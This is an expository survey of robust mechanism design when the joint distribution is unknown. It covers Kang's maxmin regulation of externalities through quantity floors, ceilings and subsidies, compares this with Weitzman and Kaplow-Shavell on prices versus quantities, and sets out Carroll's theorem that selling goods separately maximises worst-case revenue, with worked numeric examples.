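Let T be the random set of events that occur under the worst coupling. Event i belongs to T with probability p_i, so this rate equals the average, over T, of the total extra cost of adding each member of T to S separately. That total is at least f(S ∪ T) − f(S) because the cost is submodular, and f(S ∪ T) is at least f(T) because the cost is monotone. The average of f(T) is W, so the rate is at least W − f(S). If the cost is never negative, the average cost therefore reaches at least (1 − 1/e)W by the end of the hour.

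This is useful because the worst coupling of many variables can be very hard to compute for such costs, whereas an analyst can estimate the average cost under independence by simulation. Suppose every available policy has a monotone submodular cost, and the decision-maker picks the policy with the lowest average cost under independence. That policy's worst-case cost is at most 1.58 times its cost under independence. Its cost under independence is no higher than the maxmin policy's, which is no higher than the maxmin policy's worst-case cost. The chosen policy's worst-case cost is therefore at most 1.58 times the lowest worst-case cost of any available policy.

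When events make each other worse, no fixed factor limits how much the worst case can exceed the independent case. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time can fail together 100 times as often as they would if they were independent, and three can all fail together 10,000 times as often.

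## Regulating an externality when its link to demand is unknown

An *externality* is a harm or benefit that a person's choice has on others. A vaccination protects people the vaccinated person might have infected, and a car journey pollutes the air that others breathe. The standard remedy, proposed by Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the harm or a subsidy equal to the benefit, so that the price each consumer faces reflects the full effect of her choice. This is harder to apply when the effect differs from person to person and the regulator cannot observe each person's effect.

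Kang looks for the policy with the highest worst-case welfare when the regulator knows only the distribution of demand and the average external benefit per unit, μ. The regulator may use any price schedule, but the best one is a quantity rule, which economists have often considered inferior to a tax or subsidy.

### What a price schedule can achieve

Each person has a demand type θ and gets u(q, θ) from consuming q units, and an extra unit is worth more to someone with a higher θ. A unit costs c to produce. It also gives other people a benefit ξ, which is never negative and varies between consumers. Let m(θ) be the average of ξ among people of type θ. If type θ consumes q(θ), average welfare is

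E[u(q(θ), θ) − c q(θ) + m(θ) q(θ)].

Payments drop out because they only move money between consumers and the government. Only the last term is uncertain, because m could be any non-negative function whose average across the population is μ.

However elaborate her schedule, the regulator cannot treat people with the same demand differently according to their external benefit ξ. That benefit goes to others, so it does not affect which offer a person prefers. If the regulator asked people to report ξ, everyone would give whichever answer earned the better deal.

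Second, consumption cannot fall as demand rises. Suppose Ann values every extra unit more than Ben does, and both face the same price schedule. If Ben chooses five units over three, the two extra units are worth at least their extra price to him. They are worth even more to Ann, so she will not choose three.

### Why the best policy is a floor

Since consumption rises with demand, nature does the most damage by giving the external benefit to the people who want the good least. Let q_min be the smallest quantity anyone consumes. Because m is never negative and averages μ, the average of m(θ)q(θ) is at least μ q_min. Nature can get as close to this bound as it likes by giving the 1/n of people with the lowest demand an average benefit of nμ and everyone else none. The worst-case welfare of any policy is therefore

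E[u(q(θ), θ) − c q(θ)] + μ q_min.

In the worst case, the external benefit depends only on the smallest quantity anyone consumes. After choosing that quantity, the regulator should let everyone who wants more buy it at cost, because changing their consumption would waste resources without raising the guarantee. The best policy is therefore a *quantity floor*, which gives each person the larger of a minimum f and q_LF(θ), the quantity type θ would buy at cost without regulation. Kang proves that no other allocation does as well.

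If the best floor is neither zero nor the largest feasible quantity, it satisfies

E[(c − u_q(f, θ)) · 1{q_LF(θ) < f}] = μ,

where u_q is the value of one more unit and the indicator 1{·} picks out the people who would otherwise consume less than f. Raising the floor slightly makes these people consume something that costs more than it is worth to them, and the left-hand side is their average loss per unit of increase, counting everyone else as zero. The right-hand side is the guaranteed gain. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know the whole demand distribution, only how costly a slightly higher floor would be.

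For example, suppose a good costs $12 a unit and the first unit is worth between $12 and $22, spread evenly across people. The value of an extra unit to each person falls by $1 with every unit consumed. Without regulation, consumption is then spread evenly between 0 and 10 units. Let μ be $0.80. At a floor of 4 units, 40% of people must consume more than they would choose, and their marginal loss averages $2. This is the best floor because 0.4 × $2 = $0.80, which equals μ.

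The table gives average welfare in dollars per person for three ways the external benefit might be distributed.

| Policy | All from those with the lowest demand | Same average benefit at every level of demand | All from those with the highest demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 16.67 | 20.67 | 24.67 |
| Subsidy of $0.80 a unit | 16.99 | 20.99 | 24.99 |
| Floor of 4 units | 18.80 | 20.24 | 23.60 |

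The first column contains the worst cases, and the floor does much better than the other policies there. In the other two columns it does worse than no intervention, while the subsidy beats no intervention by $0.32 in every column. A regulator who adopts the floor therefore gives up a small but certain improvement to protect against a particular pattern of benefits. That seems reasonable if she takes the pattern seriously, but the maxmin rule does not take into account how likely it is.

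Kang also considers a regulator who values revenue. If she weights each dollar of revenue by λ and requires a minimum level of average consumer utility, the policy keeps the same form, with μ replaced by μ/λ. With λ = 2 in the example, the floor falls from 4 units to about 2.8.

### When the regulator knows the direction of selection

*Selection* describes how the external benefit varies with demand. It is positive if people with higher demand generate a larger average benefit per unit, so that m rises with θ, and negative if they generate a smaller one. Knowing whether selection is positive or negative excludes some joint distributions from the worst-case evaluation.

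Under positive selection, nature can no longer give the whole benefit to the people who consume least. Both m and q now rise with θ, or at least never fall, so their covariance cannot be negative and

E[m(θ)q(θ)] ≥ μ E[q(θ)].

The two sides are equal if m(θ) = μ for everyone, so a constant conditional benefit is the worst case for every policy. This condition is weaker than independence, since the spread of ξ may still vary with demand as long as its average does not. The regulator then faces the problem that Pigou solved, in which each unit brings the same benefit. The best policy is a uniform subsidy of μ, which the regulator can set without any information about demand. In the example, the middle column of the table now gives the guarantees, and the subsidy has the highest, 20.99.

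Under negative selection, all the benefit could still go to the people with the lowest demand, so the floor remains optimal and still guarantees 18.80. In this problem, learning that selection is negative would therefore not raise the welfare a regulator can guarantee, though learning that it is positive would.

The uniform subsidy of μ is surprising because economists have warned against using the simple average. Peter Diamond showed in 1973 that, when the joint distribution is known, the best uniform rate weights each person's externality by how strongly her demand responds to price. Suppose half the population buys three more units for each dollar off the price and generates a benefit of $1 a unit, while the other half buys one more unit and generates $3 a unit. The average benefit is $2, but the best uniform subsidy is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/4 = $1.50. Kang's theorem supports the simple average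 when the regulator knows the direction of selection but not the details that Diamond's formula requires.

The direction of selection is often uncertain. Kang suggests that positive selection is plausible for HPV and mpox vaccines, since people who expect to be exposed may want them more, and for electric cars, since people who drive a lot save more on fuel and cut emissions more by switching. Selection may have been negative for COVID-19 vaccines, if cautious people were the keenest to get them.

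### Harmful goods

The results are reversed if consumption harms others. In the worst case, the harm comes from the people who consume most, so it equals μ times the largest quantity anyone consumes. The best policy is a ceiling, with no tax below it. In the example, if each unit did an average of $0.80 of harm instead of good, the ceiling would be 6 units. It would restrict the 40% of people who want more, and their marginal loss would average $2. The ceiling is also optimal if the regulator knows that the heaviest consumers do the most harm per unit. If she knows that they do the least, a uniform tax of μ is best.

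As evidence that extreme concentration is realistic, Kang cites a finding that 8% of American drinkers consume 51% of all drinks. This shows that consumption is concentrated, but not that harm per drink is. He also cites more relevant findings that the harm from alcohol rises disproportionately with the amount a person drinks, and that a small share of cars causes much of the tailpipe pollution. But the regulator can also learn something about the joint distribution from such data, so she no longer needs to guard against every possible one.

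The same reasoning applies to waiting in line. Suppose a public programme has too few places, and people differ in how many hours they would wait for one and in how much they value an hour of their time. A queue gives places to those willing to wait longest, which may help if they place a low value on their time. But the people who value their time most could be those who will wait only briefly, and they would get nothing. Kang shows that a lottery with no waiting has the highest worst-case welfare when the regulator knows the distribution of willingness to wait but only the average value of an hour.

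### A mandate or a subsidy

For a vaccine, each person consumes one unit or none, so a floor of one unit is a mandate. Suppose the value people place on vaccination is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a dose costs 0.6. Without intervention, people who value it above 0.6 buy it, and the surplus averaged over the whole population is 0.4²/2 = 0.08. In the worst case, the external benefit adds nothing to this, because it would come entirely from vaccinating people who do not buy.

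A mandate yields 0.5 − 0.6 + μ = μ − 0.1, which exceeds 0.08 when μ is above 0.18. This threshold equals the average loss from vaccinating people who value a dose at less than it costs. If μ is below 0.18, the regulator should do nothing. Vaccinating those who would not buy a dose with some probability between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the guarantee is linear in that probability and is therefore highest at 0 or 1.

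| Policy | Unknown selection, μ = 0.1 | Unknown selection, μ = 0.3 | Positive selection, μ = 0.1 | Positive selection, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Mandate | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Subsidy of μ | 0.075 | 0.035 | 0.125 | 0.245 |

With unknown selection, a subsidy is worse than no intervention at both values of μ. It pays for extra doses that cost more than they are worth to the buyers, and the regulator cannot be sure that any of these buyers would have infected anyone. Only a mandate is certain to reach the people who would infect others. With positive selection, the subsidy is best at both values of μ.

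A regulator who knew the joint distribution would impose a mandate less often. Suppose μ is 0.3 and the regulator knows that the average benefit is the same at every level of demand. Vaccinating someone who values the dose at 0.1 then yields 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the regulator would set a price of 0.3, which leaves that person out. Kang shows more generally that whenever a mandate is optimal for a regulator who knows the joint distribution, it is also optimal for one who knows only the average, but the converse does not hold.

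### Bounds on the benefit

In the worst case above, a tiny group of people can each generate an enormous benefit. If the regulator knows that ξ lies between two limits, it can rule this out. The best policy under unknown selection is then a *two-tier subsidy*, which pays the upper limit on each unit up to a threshold and the lower limit on every unit after that.

In the example with continuous quantities, suppose the benefit lies between $0 and $2 a unit and still averages $0.80. In the worst case, the 40% of people who consume least generate $2 a unit and everyone else generates no benefit. The regulator should pay $2 a unit on the first five units and nothing beyond. People who would have bought fewer than three units then buy two more, those who would have bought between three and five buy exactly five, and everyone else buys the same amount as before. This guarantees 19.03, compared with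 18.80 for the floor of four units.

As the upper limit rises, the first units become cheaper. Once the limit reaches $4, a $4 subsidy leads even the least interested person to buy four units, and the policy has the same effect as the floor. In general, the floor is optimal whenever the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is at least the cost of a unit. If the lower limit is positive, the regulator should add a uniform subsidy of that amount.

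### Knowing a mean and knowing a marginal

The definition of the coupling set at the start of this reference assumes that the regulator knows the full distribution of the external benefit, not only its mean. This assumption changes the recommended policy. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are this reference's own, not Kang's.

Return to the vaccine, and suppose that the benefit ξ is uniform between 0 and 2μ. The regulator still doesn't know how ξ goes with the value people place on vaccination. Since consumption rises with demand and welfare contains the product of benefit and quantity, the worst coupling is the countermonotone one for every policy she could choose. Under it, a person who values the dose at v has an external benefit of 2μ(1 − v), and vaccinating her yields

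v − 0.6 + 2μ(1 − v).

If μ is below 0.5, the worst-case net benefit of vaccinating a person rises with their value v. The regulator should therefore vaccinate everyone for whom it is positive, and a single price achieves this. At μ = 0.1 the best price is 0.5, a subsidy of 0.1. Its worst-case value is 0.10, compared with 0.096 without intervention and 0 under a mandate.

| Average benefit μ | Only the mean | The mean, and limits of 0 and 2μ | Uniform between 0 and 2μ |
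|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No intervention: 0.08 | No intervention: 0.08 | Price of 0.5: 0.10 |
| 0.2 | Mandate: 0.10 | Price of 0.2: 0.12 | Price of 0.33: 0.133 |
| 0.3 | Mandate: 0.20 | Mandate: 0.20 | Mandate: 0.20 |

At μ = 0.2, a regulator who knows only the mean chooses a mandate, and one who knows the full marginal chooses a subsidy, although the second knows no more about selection than the first. A known marginal limits how much of the benefit any small group can generate. If ξ is uniform between 0 and 2μ, the 10% of people with the largest benefits generate only 19% of the total, so leaving out the least willing people puts less of the benefit at risk. If only the mean is known, those 10% could generate the total.

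Limits on the benefit have a smaller effect, because everyone could still be at one limit or the other. At μ = 0.1, half the population could have a benefit of 0.2 and the rest none. The guarantee is then no higher than when only the mean is known, and a subsidy of 0.2 does only as well as no intervention.

The choice between price and quantity also changes in the example with continuous quantities. If the benefit is uniformly distributed between $0 and $1.60, the floor of four units guarantees 19.38 and the uniform subsidy of $0.80 guarantees 19.65. The best policy guarantees 19.76 with no floor and a subsidy that starts at about $1.90 on the first unit and falls steadily to zero by the tenth.

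Kang argues that policymakers rarely have credible information about the shape of the externality distribution, especially its tails, and that when they do, it may be more natural for them to adopt a single joint distribution. The second point is less convincing. Kang's example of available information is the average number of social contacts people have. A survey that measures this average will usually also record how contacts vary across respondents, but it may not record what they would pay for a vaccine. A regulator with such a survey knows the two marginal distributions but not the joint distribution, and a floor may be needlessly cautious for her.

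### Older arguments about prices and quantities

The modern debate began with Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), whose title Kang's paper shares. Weitzman's planner wants an industry to produce something useful, such as clean air, but is unsure of its costs and benefits. She can set either one price or one quantity. Weitzman considered only these two instruments because they are simple and familiar, and he acknowledged that he had no deeper reason to exclude more elaborate schedules.

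If the uncertainties about cost and benefit are independent, the advantage of the price over the quantity is approximately

σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²),

where σ² is the variance of marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is zero or negative. The price is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. A price lets the firm produce more when production is cheap, but it also makes output uncertain, which is costly if benefits fall off quickly.

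In a footnote, Weitzman allowed costs and benefits to be correlated. If κ is the covariance between marginal cost and marginal benefit, and marginal benefit does not vary with quantity, the advantage of a price over a quantity is (σ² − 2κ)/(2C″). A positive covariance reduces this advantage, because a firm facing a price cuts output when costs are high, which is when output tends to be more valuable.

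Suppose a firm's marginal cost of cutting pollution by q units is equally likely to be q or q + 2 dollars, and each unit cut is worth $6 on average. Ordering the firm to cut 5 units yields an expected net benefit of $12.50. A price of $6 per unit leads the firm to cut 6 units when its costs are low and 4 when they are high, which yields $13 if costs and benefits are unrelated. But if each unit cut is worth $12 when costs are high and nothing when they are low, the price yields only $7, while the order still yields $12.50.

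Kang applies the worst-case rule to this problem and lets the regulator use any payment schedule. If the regulator knows only the distribution of costs and the average benefit, the best policy is to require the same quantity whatever the cost, set where expected marginal cost equals μ. In the example, that is 5 units. The regulator could enforce this with tradable permits, which would let the firms with the lowest costs make most of the cuts. If the regulator knows that cuts tend to be more valuable when they cost less, the best policy is instead to pay μ per unit.

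Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, objected that Weitzman's comparison depends on limiting the government to a constant tax rate. Income tax rates already vary with income, and a pollution tax rate could likewise vary with emissions. If a single firm faces a tax equal to the expected harm at each level of emissions, it weighs its own costs against that harm and chooses the level that an official who knew those costs would choose, given what is known about the harm. A quota can do no better, since it is equivalent to a tax schedule with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate beyond it.

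Kang's result is consistent with this argument. In both cases the regulator may choose any schedule, including a quota. Kaplow and Shavell assume that harm and the cost of control are uncorrelated, and add that if the two were correlated, the best tax schedule would be different but still superior to a quota. Designing that schedule requires knowing the correlation. When the regulator does not know it and uses the worst-case rule, the best schedule is a quota.

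The disagreement is therefore about whether zero correlation is a reasonable assumption. Kaplow and Shavell defend it by pointing out that how a pollutant affects the body has little to do with the technology for removing it. This argument is persuasive for factories but less so for consumption, where the same habits, such as caution about infection, often determine both what people want and how they affect others.

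A regulator who knows the joint distribution can sometimes still prefer a quantity rule. *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities* (Kang, 2024) gives the example of guns. If the people who most want guns also impose the most harm, and the harm is large enough, a tax would deter the less dangerous buyers first, and the best policy may be to ban guns for everyone. Similarly, *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) finds that when distributing public resources, it can be best to ration some goods below the market price if a low willingness to pay is a strong sign of need. In both papers, non-market rules follow from a strong and known correlation, whereas in Kang's 2026 paper they follow from not knowing the correlation.

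The value of measuring the joint distribution also depends on the good. Kang (2024) shows that, when the distribution is known, the gain from replacing the best uniform tax with the best varying one equals the suitably weighted part of the variance in the externality that consumption explains. Using existing estimates for cars, Kang calculates that the best varying tax on miles driven would do 9.5% better than the best uniform one, or about $2.5 million a year. The marginal rate would fall as people drove more, the opposite of how a ceiling works.

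## Selling several goods when the correlation of values is unknown

A seller of several goods may lack the same kind of information as Kang's regulator. Sales records help her estimate how much buyers value each good, but may not show whether people who value one good highly also value the others highly. She would need to know this to decide whether to sell the goods together. Carroll proved that pricing each good separately, as most shops do, maximises a seller's worst-case revenue.

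### Screening

*Screening* means offering a menu of options so that people with different private information choose different ones. A café might sell tea and cake for $1 each, sell them only together for $3, or sell a ticket that gives a three-in-four chance of a cake. Such a menu is a *mechanism*, a rule that sets which goods each type of buyer gets, perhaps at random, and what she pays. The mechanism must be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no buyer prefers the goods and payment meant for another type, and *individually rational*, meaning that no buyer would rather walk away. Any menu meets both conditions if buyers can choose freely from it or buy nothing.

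Carroll assumes that preferences are additive, meaning that tea and cake together are worth the sum of their separate values. The seller knows the marginals but not the coupling. Let R_g be the most she could earn from good g if she sold nothing else, and let t(θ) be what a buyer of type θ pays. The theorem is that, for every mechanism,

inf over π in Π of E_π[t(θ)] ≤ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G,

where G is the number of goods. Selling each good separately, by the best mechanism for that good alone, earns exactly the right-hand side. For a single good, the best mechanism is one posted price, even if the seller may use lotteries. She should therefore charge for each good the price she would choose if it were her only product.

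For example, suppose the value of a jazz ticket is spread evenly between $0 and $100 across buyers, and so is the value of an opera ticket. The best price for each is $50, which half of the buyers accept, so selling the tickets separately earns a total of $50 per buyer. Selling the pair for $82 would earn about $54 per buyer if the two values were independent. But under some joint distributions, 82% of buyers value the pair at just below $82, and selling it at that price earns only about $15 per buyer. No single price for the pair guarantees more than $25 per buyer.

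The theorem applies beyond posted prices, for example when each component is a product that comes in several qualities. Carroll places no restriction on how preferences vary within a component. A seller who serves many buyers also can't improve her guarantee by learning the coupling as she goes, because there is a coupling under which she would earn no more than the guarantee even if she knew it from the start.

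### Why constant revenue is not a proof

Separate prices earn the same under every coupling because the payment for each good depends only on the buyer's value for that good. But as policy B showed, a policy with constant earnings can have a lower worst case than another policy. To prove that separate prices are optimal in the worst case, Carroll therefore had to find a least favourable coupling, under which no mechanism earns more than separate prices.

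The two most obvious candidates fail. Suppose half of the customers value tea at $1 and the other half at $2, and the same is true of cake. Let t be the share of customers who value both at $2, which is also the share who value both at $1.

| | Cake worth $1 | Cake worth $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea worth $1 | t | ½ − t |
| Tea worth $2 | ½ − t | t |

Each good alone earns $1 per customer, whether its price is $1 or $2, so separate prices earn $2. Selling the pair for $3 attracts everyone except the fraction t who value both at $1, so it earns $3(1 − t). Under independence t is ¼ and the bundle earns $2.25, so independence can't be least favourable. The bundle's advantage grows with the number of goods, because the total value of many independent goods is easy to predict. With 100 independent goods worth between $0 and $100 each, a seller could offer them all for $4,500 and sell to about 96%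 of buyers, earning about $4,300 per buyer, compared with $2,500 from separate prices.

The comonotone coupling, t = ½, works for tea and cake. Every customer values the two equally, so the seller is in effect selling one good at twice the scale and can earn at most $2. But it can fail when the marginals differ. In Carroll's example, tea is worth $1 or $2 with equal probability, and cake is worth $2, $3 or $4 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The best separate prices earn $1 from tea and $2 from cake. Under the comonotone coupling, the seller can earn more by charging $1 for tea, $3 for cake and $5 for both.

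| Tea value, cake value | Share | Buys | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $2 | 1/3 | Tea | $1 |
| $1, $3 | 1/6 | Cake | $3 |
| $2, $4 | 1/2 | Both | $5 |

This earns 1/3 + 1/2 + 5/2 = 10/3, or about $3.33, assuming that customers who are indifferent between options choose the more expensive one. A seller of tea alone can't treat the customers in the top two rows differently, because both groups value tea at $1. Selling cake too lets her tell them apart. This is useful because if she offered tea to the customers in the middle row, those in the bottom row would be tempted to pose as them and pay less.

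When tea is the only product, a customer who values it more must receive it at least as often, which economists call the *monotonicity constraint*. With two products the constraint is looser, since a customer can give up tea in exchange for cake. Carroll shows that the comonotone coupling is least favourable when the constraint is not binding for any good on its own. His condition concerns the *virtual value*,

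θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

where F is the cumulative distribution of values and f is its density. It measures the extra revenue from selling to buyers with value θ, after allowing for the lower price that everyone with a higher value will then pay. If it is negative below some price and positive above it, for each good, the comonotone coupling works. For the concert tickets the virtual value is 2θ − 100, which changes sign once, at $50.

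### The coupling that works

For the general case, Carroll extends virtual values to any screening problem with finitely many types. Finding the best mechanism is then a linear programme, which has a dual variable, or shadow price, for each constraint. Let λ[θ̂ → θ] be the shadow price of stopping type θ̂ from posing as type θ. If u(a, θ) is the value to type θ of receiving the goods a, its *generalised virtual value* is

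u(a, θ) − Σ_θ̂ (λ[θ̂ → θ]/π(θ)) × (u(a, θ̂) − u(a, θ)).

The sum is the cost of making θ's option more tempting to everyone who might pose as θ. No mechanism earns more than the average, over types, of the highest generalised virtual value each type can have, provided that the shadow prices satisfy

Σ_θ̂ λ[θ → θ̂] − Σ_θ̂ λ[θ̂ → θ] + κ[θ] = π(θ) for every θ,

where κ[θ] is the shadow price of keeping type θ from walking away.

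In the example, tea is worth $1 or $2 with equal probability. When tea is sold alone, the shadow price is ½ on the constraint that stops a $2 customer from posing as a $1 customer, and 1 on the constraint that keeps a $1 customer from walking away. The virtual value of serving a $1 customer is therefore 1 − (½ ÷ ½) × (2 − 1) = 0, and that of serving a $2 customer is 2. The average is $1, which is the maximum revenue from selling tea alone.

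Carroll looks for a coupling under which the virtual value of a pair of goods is the sum of the separate virtual values. Separate selling then maximises virtual value for every type, so no mechanism earns more under that coupling. This works if the only misreports that matter change the value of one good at a time, and if the shadow price of each such misreport is the single-good shadow price multiplied by π(θ)/π_g(θ_g), the share of the joint type divided by the share of its g-th component. Substituting these shadow prices into the condition above gives a system of linear equations in the unknown joint shares π(θ).

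He solves the system by noticing that the same equations describe the long-run behaviour of a *Markov process*, here a random process that jumps between types. For tea and cake, each worth $1 or $2, the process starts with both values at $1. Each value that is at $1 jumps to $2 at a rate of one per hour, independently of the other. A reset sends both values back to $1, also at a rate of one per hour. The coupling is the share of time the process spends at each pair of values.

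The process leaves ($1, $1) at rate 2, since either value can jump, and returns there at rate 1 from anywhere else. If p is the share of time it spends there, balancing departures and returns gives 2p = 1 − p, so p = 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/6 for each mixed pair and 1/3 for ($2, $2). The marginals are correct because each good's value jumps up at rate 1 and falls back at rate 1 whatever the other's value is, so it spends half the time at each level. The coupling has a positive correlation because the resets bring both values down together.

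Here t = 1/3, at which the $3 bundle earns $2. No other mechanism earns more, because each buyer is worth at most $2 for every good she values at $2, and the average buyer has one such good. Each mechanism's revenue is linear in t, so the highest attainable revenue is convex in t. That revenue is never below $2, and it equals $2 at both t = 1/3 and t = ½, so it equals $2 everywhere in between. Separate prices are therefore optimal for a seller who knows that t is at least 1/3, and the bundle earns more than they do whenever t is lower.

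In the example with three cake values, the construction gives these shares.

| | Cake worth $2 | Cake worth $3 | Cake worth $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea worth $1 | 15/60 | 6/60 | 9/60 |
| Tea worth $2 | 5/60 | 4/60 | 21/60 |

The menu that earned $3.33 under the comonotone coupling earns $2.90 here, less than the $3 from separate prices. With continuous values and no binding monotonicity constraint, all the values in the process rise steadily between resets and fall back together, which produces the comonotone coupling.

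Gravin and Lu (2018), in *Correlation-Robust Mechanism Design*, prove the theorem without finding a coupling. They suppose a better mechanism exists and take the best additive lower bound on its payments. From this bound they build separate selling schemes that collect less than the bound for every type, then show that the incentive constraints make this impossible. The proof gives less information about which couplings are bad for the seller, but it extends to buyers with limited budgets.

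### Taxing several kinds of income

Carroll also applies the theorem to a welfare problem. Suppose people can earn income from a job and from a small business, and differ in how hard they find each activity. The government observes what each person earns from each activity and knows the distribution of ability in each, but not the joint distribution. Following John Rawls, it wants to make the worst-off type as well off as possible. A person's welfare is her consumption minus her disutility of effort.

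The government can collect taxes under some schedule and return the proceeds as an equal grant to everyone. Raising every tax bill and the grant by $1 changes nothing, so the government can set taxes to leave the worst-off type with zero welfare before the grant, and then raise as much revenue as possible. This is the seller's problem, with the zero-welfare condition replacing the buyer's option to walk away. By the theorem, the government should tax each activity under its own schedule, designed as if the other activity did not exist. If the two schedules raise $3,000 and $2,000 per person, the grant is $5,000 under every coupling. The revenue from a progressive tax on total income would depend on the coupling.

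The activities can also be years of a person's life, in which case the best policy is to tax each year's income separately. In models where the planner knows how abilities evolve, the best tax usually depends on a person's whole earnings history, but few real tax systems work that way.

Carroll calls the setup highly stylised and does not offer it as a guide to tax policy. The model assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor. If it were worth less to the rich, average welfare would depend on the coupling even with separate taxes, because a concave function of total income is submodular. The planner also designs the system for the worst-off type, someone who is bad at both activities, even if no such person exists because everyone who struggles in a job runs a good business.

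### What a little knowledge changes

If the café owner learned that tea and cake values were not positively correlated, t would be at most ¼, and the $3 bundle would guarantee $2.25. Under the same restriction on correlation, separate prices were still optimal for 975 of the 1,000 random pairs of marginals that Carroll tested, although economics textbooks often say that bundling raises profit when values are negatively correlated. Each of the two goods could be worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and he computed the best guarantee by linear programming.

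The café example is unusual because its coupling has only one free number, t, which also determines the correlation. Two goods with five possible values each have a coupling with 16 free numbers, so fixing the sign of the correlation usually doesn't rule out every least favourable coupling. The experiment therefore shows that the sign is weak information, but not that separate prices do well when a seller knows much more about the coupling.

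A stronger restriction does overturn the result. Two values are *negatively affiliated* if their correlation is zero or negative not only overall but also after restricting each of them to any subset of its possible values. Carroll (2017), in *Supplement to "Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening"*, proves that, for continuous values, a bundle discount then beats separate prices. For the concert tickets, suppose the seller keeps the $50 prices and also offers both tickets for $90. If the values are independent, the offer has three effects:

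- A quarter of buyers would have bought both anyway and now pay $10 less, which costs $2.50 per buyer on average.
- Another 5% value opera above $50 and jazz at between $40 and $50. They add the jazz ticket and pay $40 more, which brings in $2.
- A further 5% add the opera ticket for the same reason, which brings in another $2.

Suppose buyers' values for each of two tickets are uniformly distributed between $0 and $100, and a seller charging $50 per ticket offers $10 off the pair. If the two values are independent, the discount gains at least $1.50 per buyer on average. Under negative affiliation, the ratio of buyers persuaded by the discount to buyers who would have bought both tickets anyway is at least as high as under independence. If hardly anyone would buy both, a small discount may gain nothing, so the proof has the seller choose at random between a small discount and a large one,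 which gives a strictly higher guarantee than separate prices. Under the comonotone coupling, where each buyer values the two tickets equally, half of buyers would have bought both anyway, so the discount costs $5 per buyer on average. It attracts only the 5% who value each ticket at between $45 and $50, and they bring in $4.50. The seller therefore loses $0.50 per buyer on average, a loss that separate prices avoid.

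When values have a continuous joint density, a seller who knows it can profit from some discount or surcharge on the bundle for almost any such density. Carroll notes that this follows from an argument McAfee, McMillan and Whinston published in 1989. But he proves that if each good has finitely many possible values and a unique best price, separate prices are optimal for some joint distribution with the given marginals and for every such distribution close enough to it. *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values* (2026) gives conditions on the marginals under which selling separately is optimal when values are independent.

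Buyers' behaviour can also affect which couplings are likely. *Bundling against Learning* (2025) studies buyers who choose what to learn about new products before they buy. If the underlying values are negatively correlated, separate sales can't be an equilibrium, because buyers would then gain by learning which product suits them better, and the seller would respond by bundling. The paper concludes that preferences formed in this way are likely to be positively correlated. This makes couplings under which separate prices do well more plausible, at least for new products.

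### Budgets and buyers who want only one item

Suppose the buyer has a fixed budget that the seller knows. Separate prices no longer earn the same revenue under every coupling, because a buyer who wants both goods may be unable to afford them. Gravin and Lu prove that the seller should split the budget among the goods in fixed shares that don't depend on the buyer's reports, and then sell each good separately as if the buyer had only that good's share to spend.

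For example, suppose the value of a jazz ticket is uniformly distributed between $0 and $100, the value of an opera ticket is uniformly distributed between $0 and $200, and the buyer's budget is $90. Without the budget, the best prices would be $50 and $100. With it, the best prices are $30 for jazz and $60 for opera. At these prices, 70% of buyers accept each offer, so the seller earns $21 + $42 = $63 per buyer on average. Since the buyer can always afford both tickets, her decision about one doesn't affect the other, and revenue is again the same under every coupling.

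Earlier work left open the case of a *unit-demand* buyer, who wants only one item. *Escaping Cannibalization?* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) shows that separation fails for this buyer, because a cheap item can take sales from an expensive one. If she values a $1 item at $1.50 and a $1,000,000 item at $1,000,000.25, she buys the cheap one, which leaves her 25 cents better off.

Suppose a tablet is worth $200 to half of buyers and a laptop is worth $1,000 to one buyer in ten, and each is worth nothing to everyone else. Selling only one of them earns an average of $100 per buyer. Let s be the share of buyers who would pay for either.

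| Prices | Choice of those who would pay for either | Revenue | Worst case (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet $200, laptop $999 | Laptop | 199.9 − 200s | $179.90 |
| Tablet $199, laptop $1,000 | Tablet | 199.5 − 1,000s | $99.50 |

Only prices that sell one item have constant revenue, and they earn at most $100. So the best guarantee comes from prices whose revenue varies with the coupling, a possibility that the argument from constant revenue overlooked. Changing each price by $1 nearly halves that guarantee. Babaioff and colleagues give examples where the advantage of such prices over constant-revenue prices grows without limit as the number of items rises.

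For any given prices, an algorithm can find the worst coupling quickly. It pairs values so that as many buyers as possible choose the cheapest item, then as many as possible of the rest choose the next cheapest, and so on, rearranging earlier pairings where this helps later ones. The resulting coupling provably maximizes the number of buyers who choose the cheapest item, one of the cheapest two, one of the cheapest three, and so on, all simultaneously. Choosing the prices is much harder. With n items, it is NP-hard even to come within a factor of about √n of the best guarantee that prices can achieve.

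A better guarantee is possible if every marginal has a *monotone hazard rate*, meaning roughly that among buyers who value an item at x or more, the share whose value is just above x does not fall as x rises. Uniform and exponential distributions have this property. Offering only the item with the highest median value, at a price equal to that median, then guarantees at least 1/3.5, or about 29%, of what any mechanism could guarantee.

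### Knowing less than the marginals, or something else

A seller may not know the marginals exactly. Carroll notes that his result still holds if she knows only a set of possible marginals for each good, as long as each set contains a single worst one. Che and Zhong (2022), in *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, analyze the case where she knows only summary statistics, such as each good's mean value and a measure of how spread out its values are.

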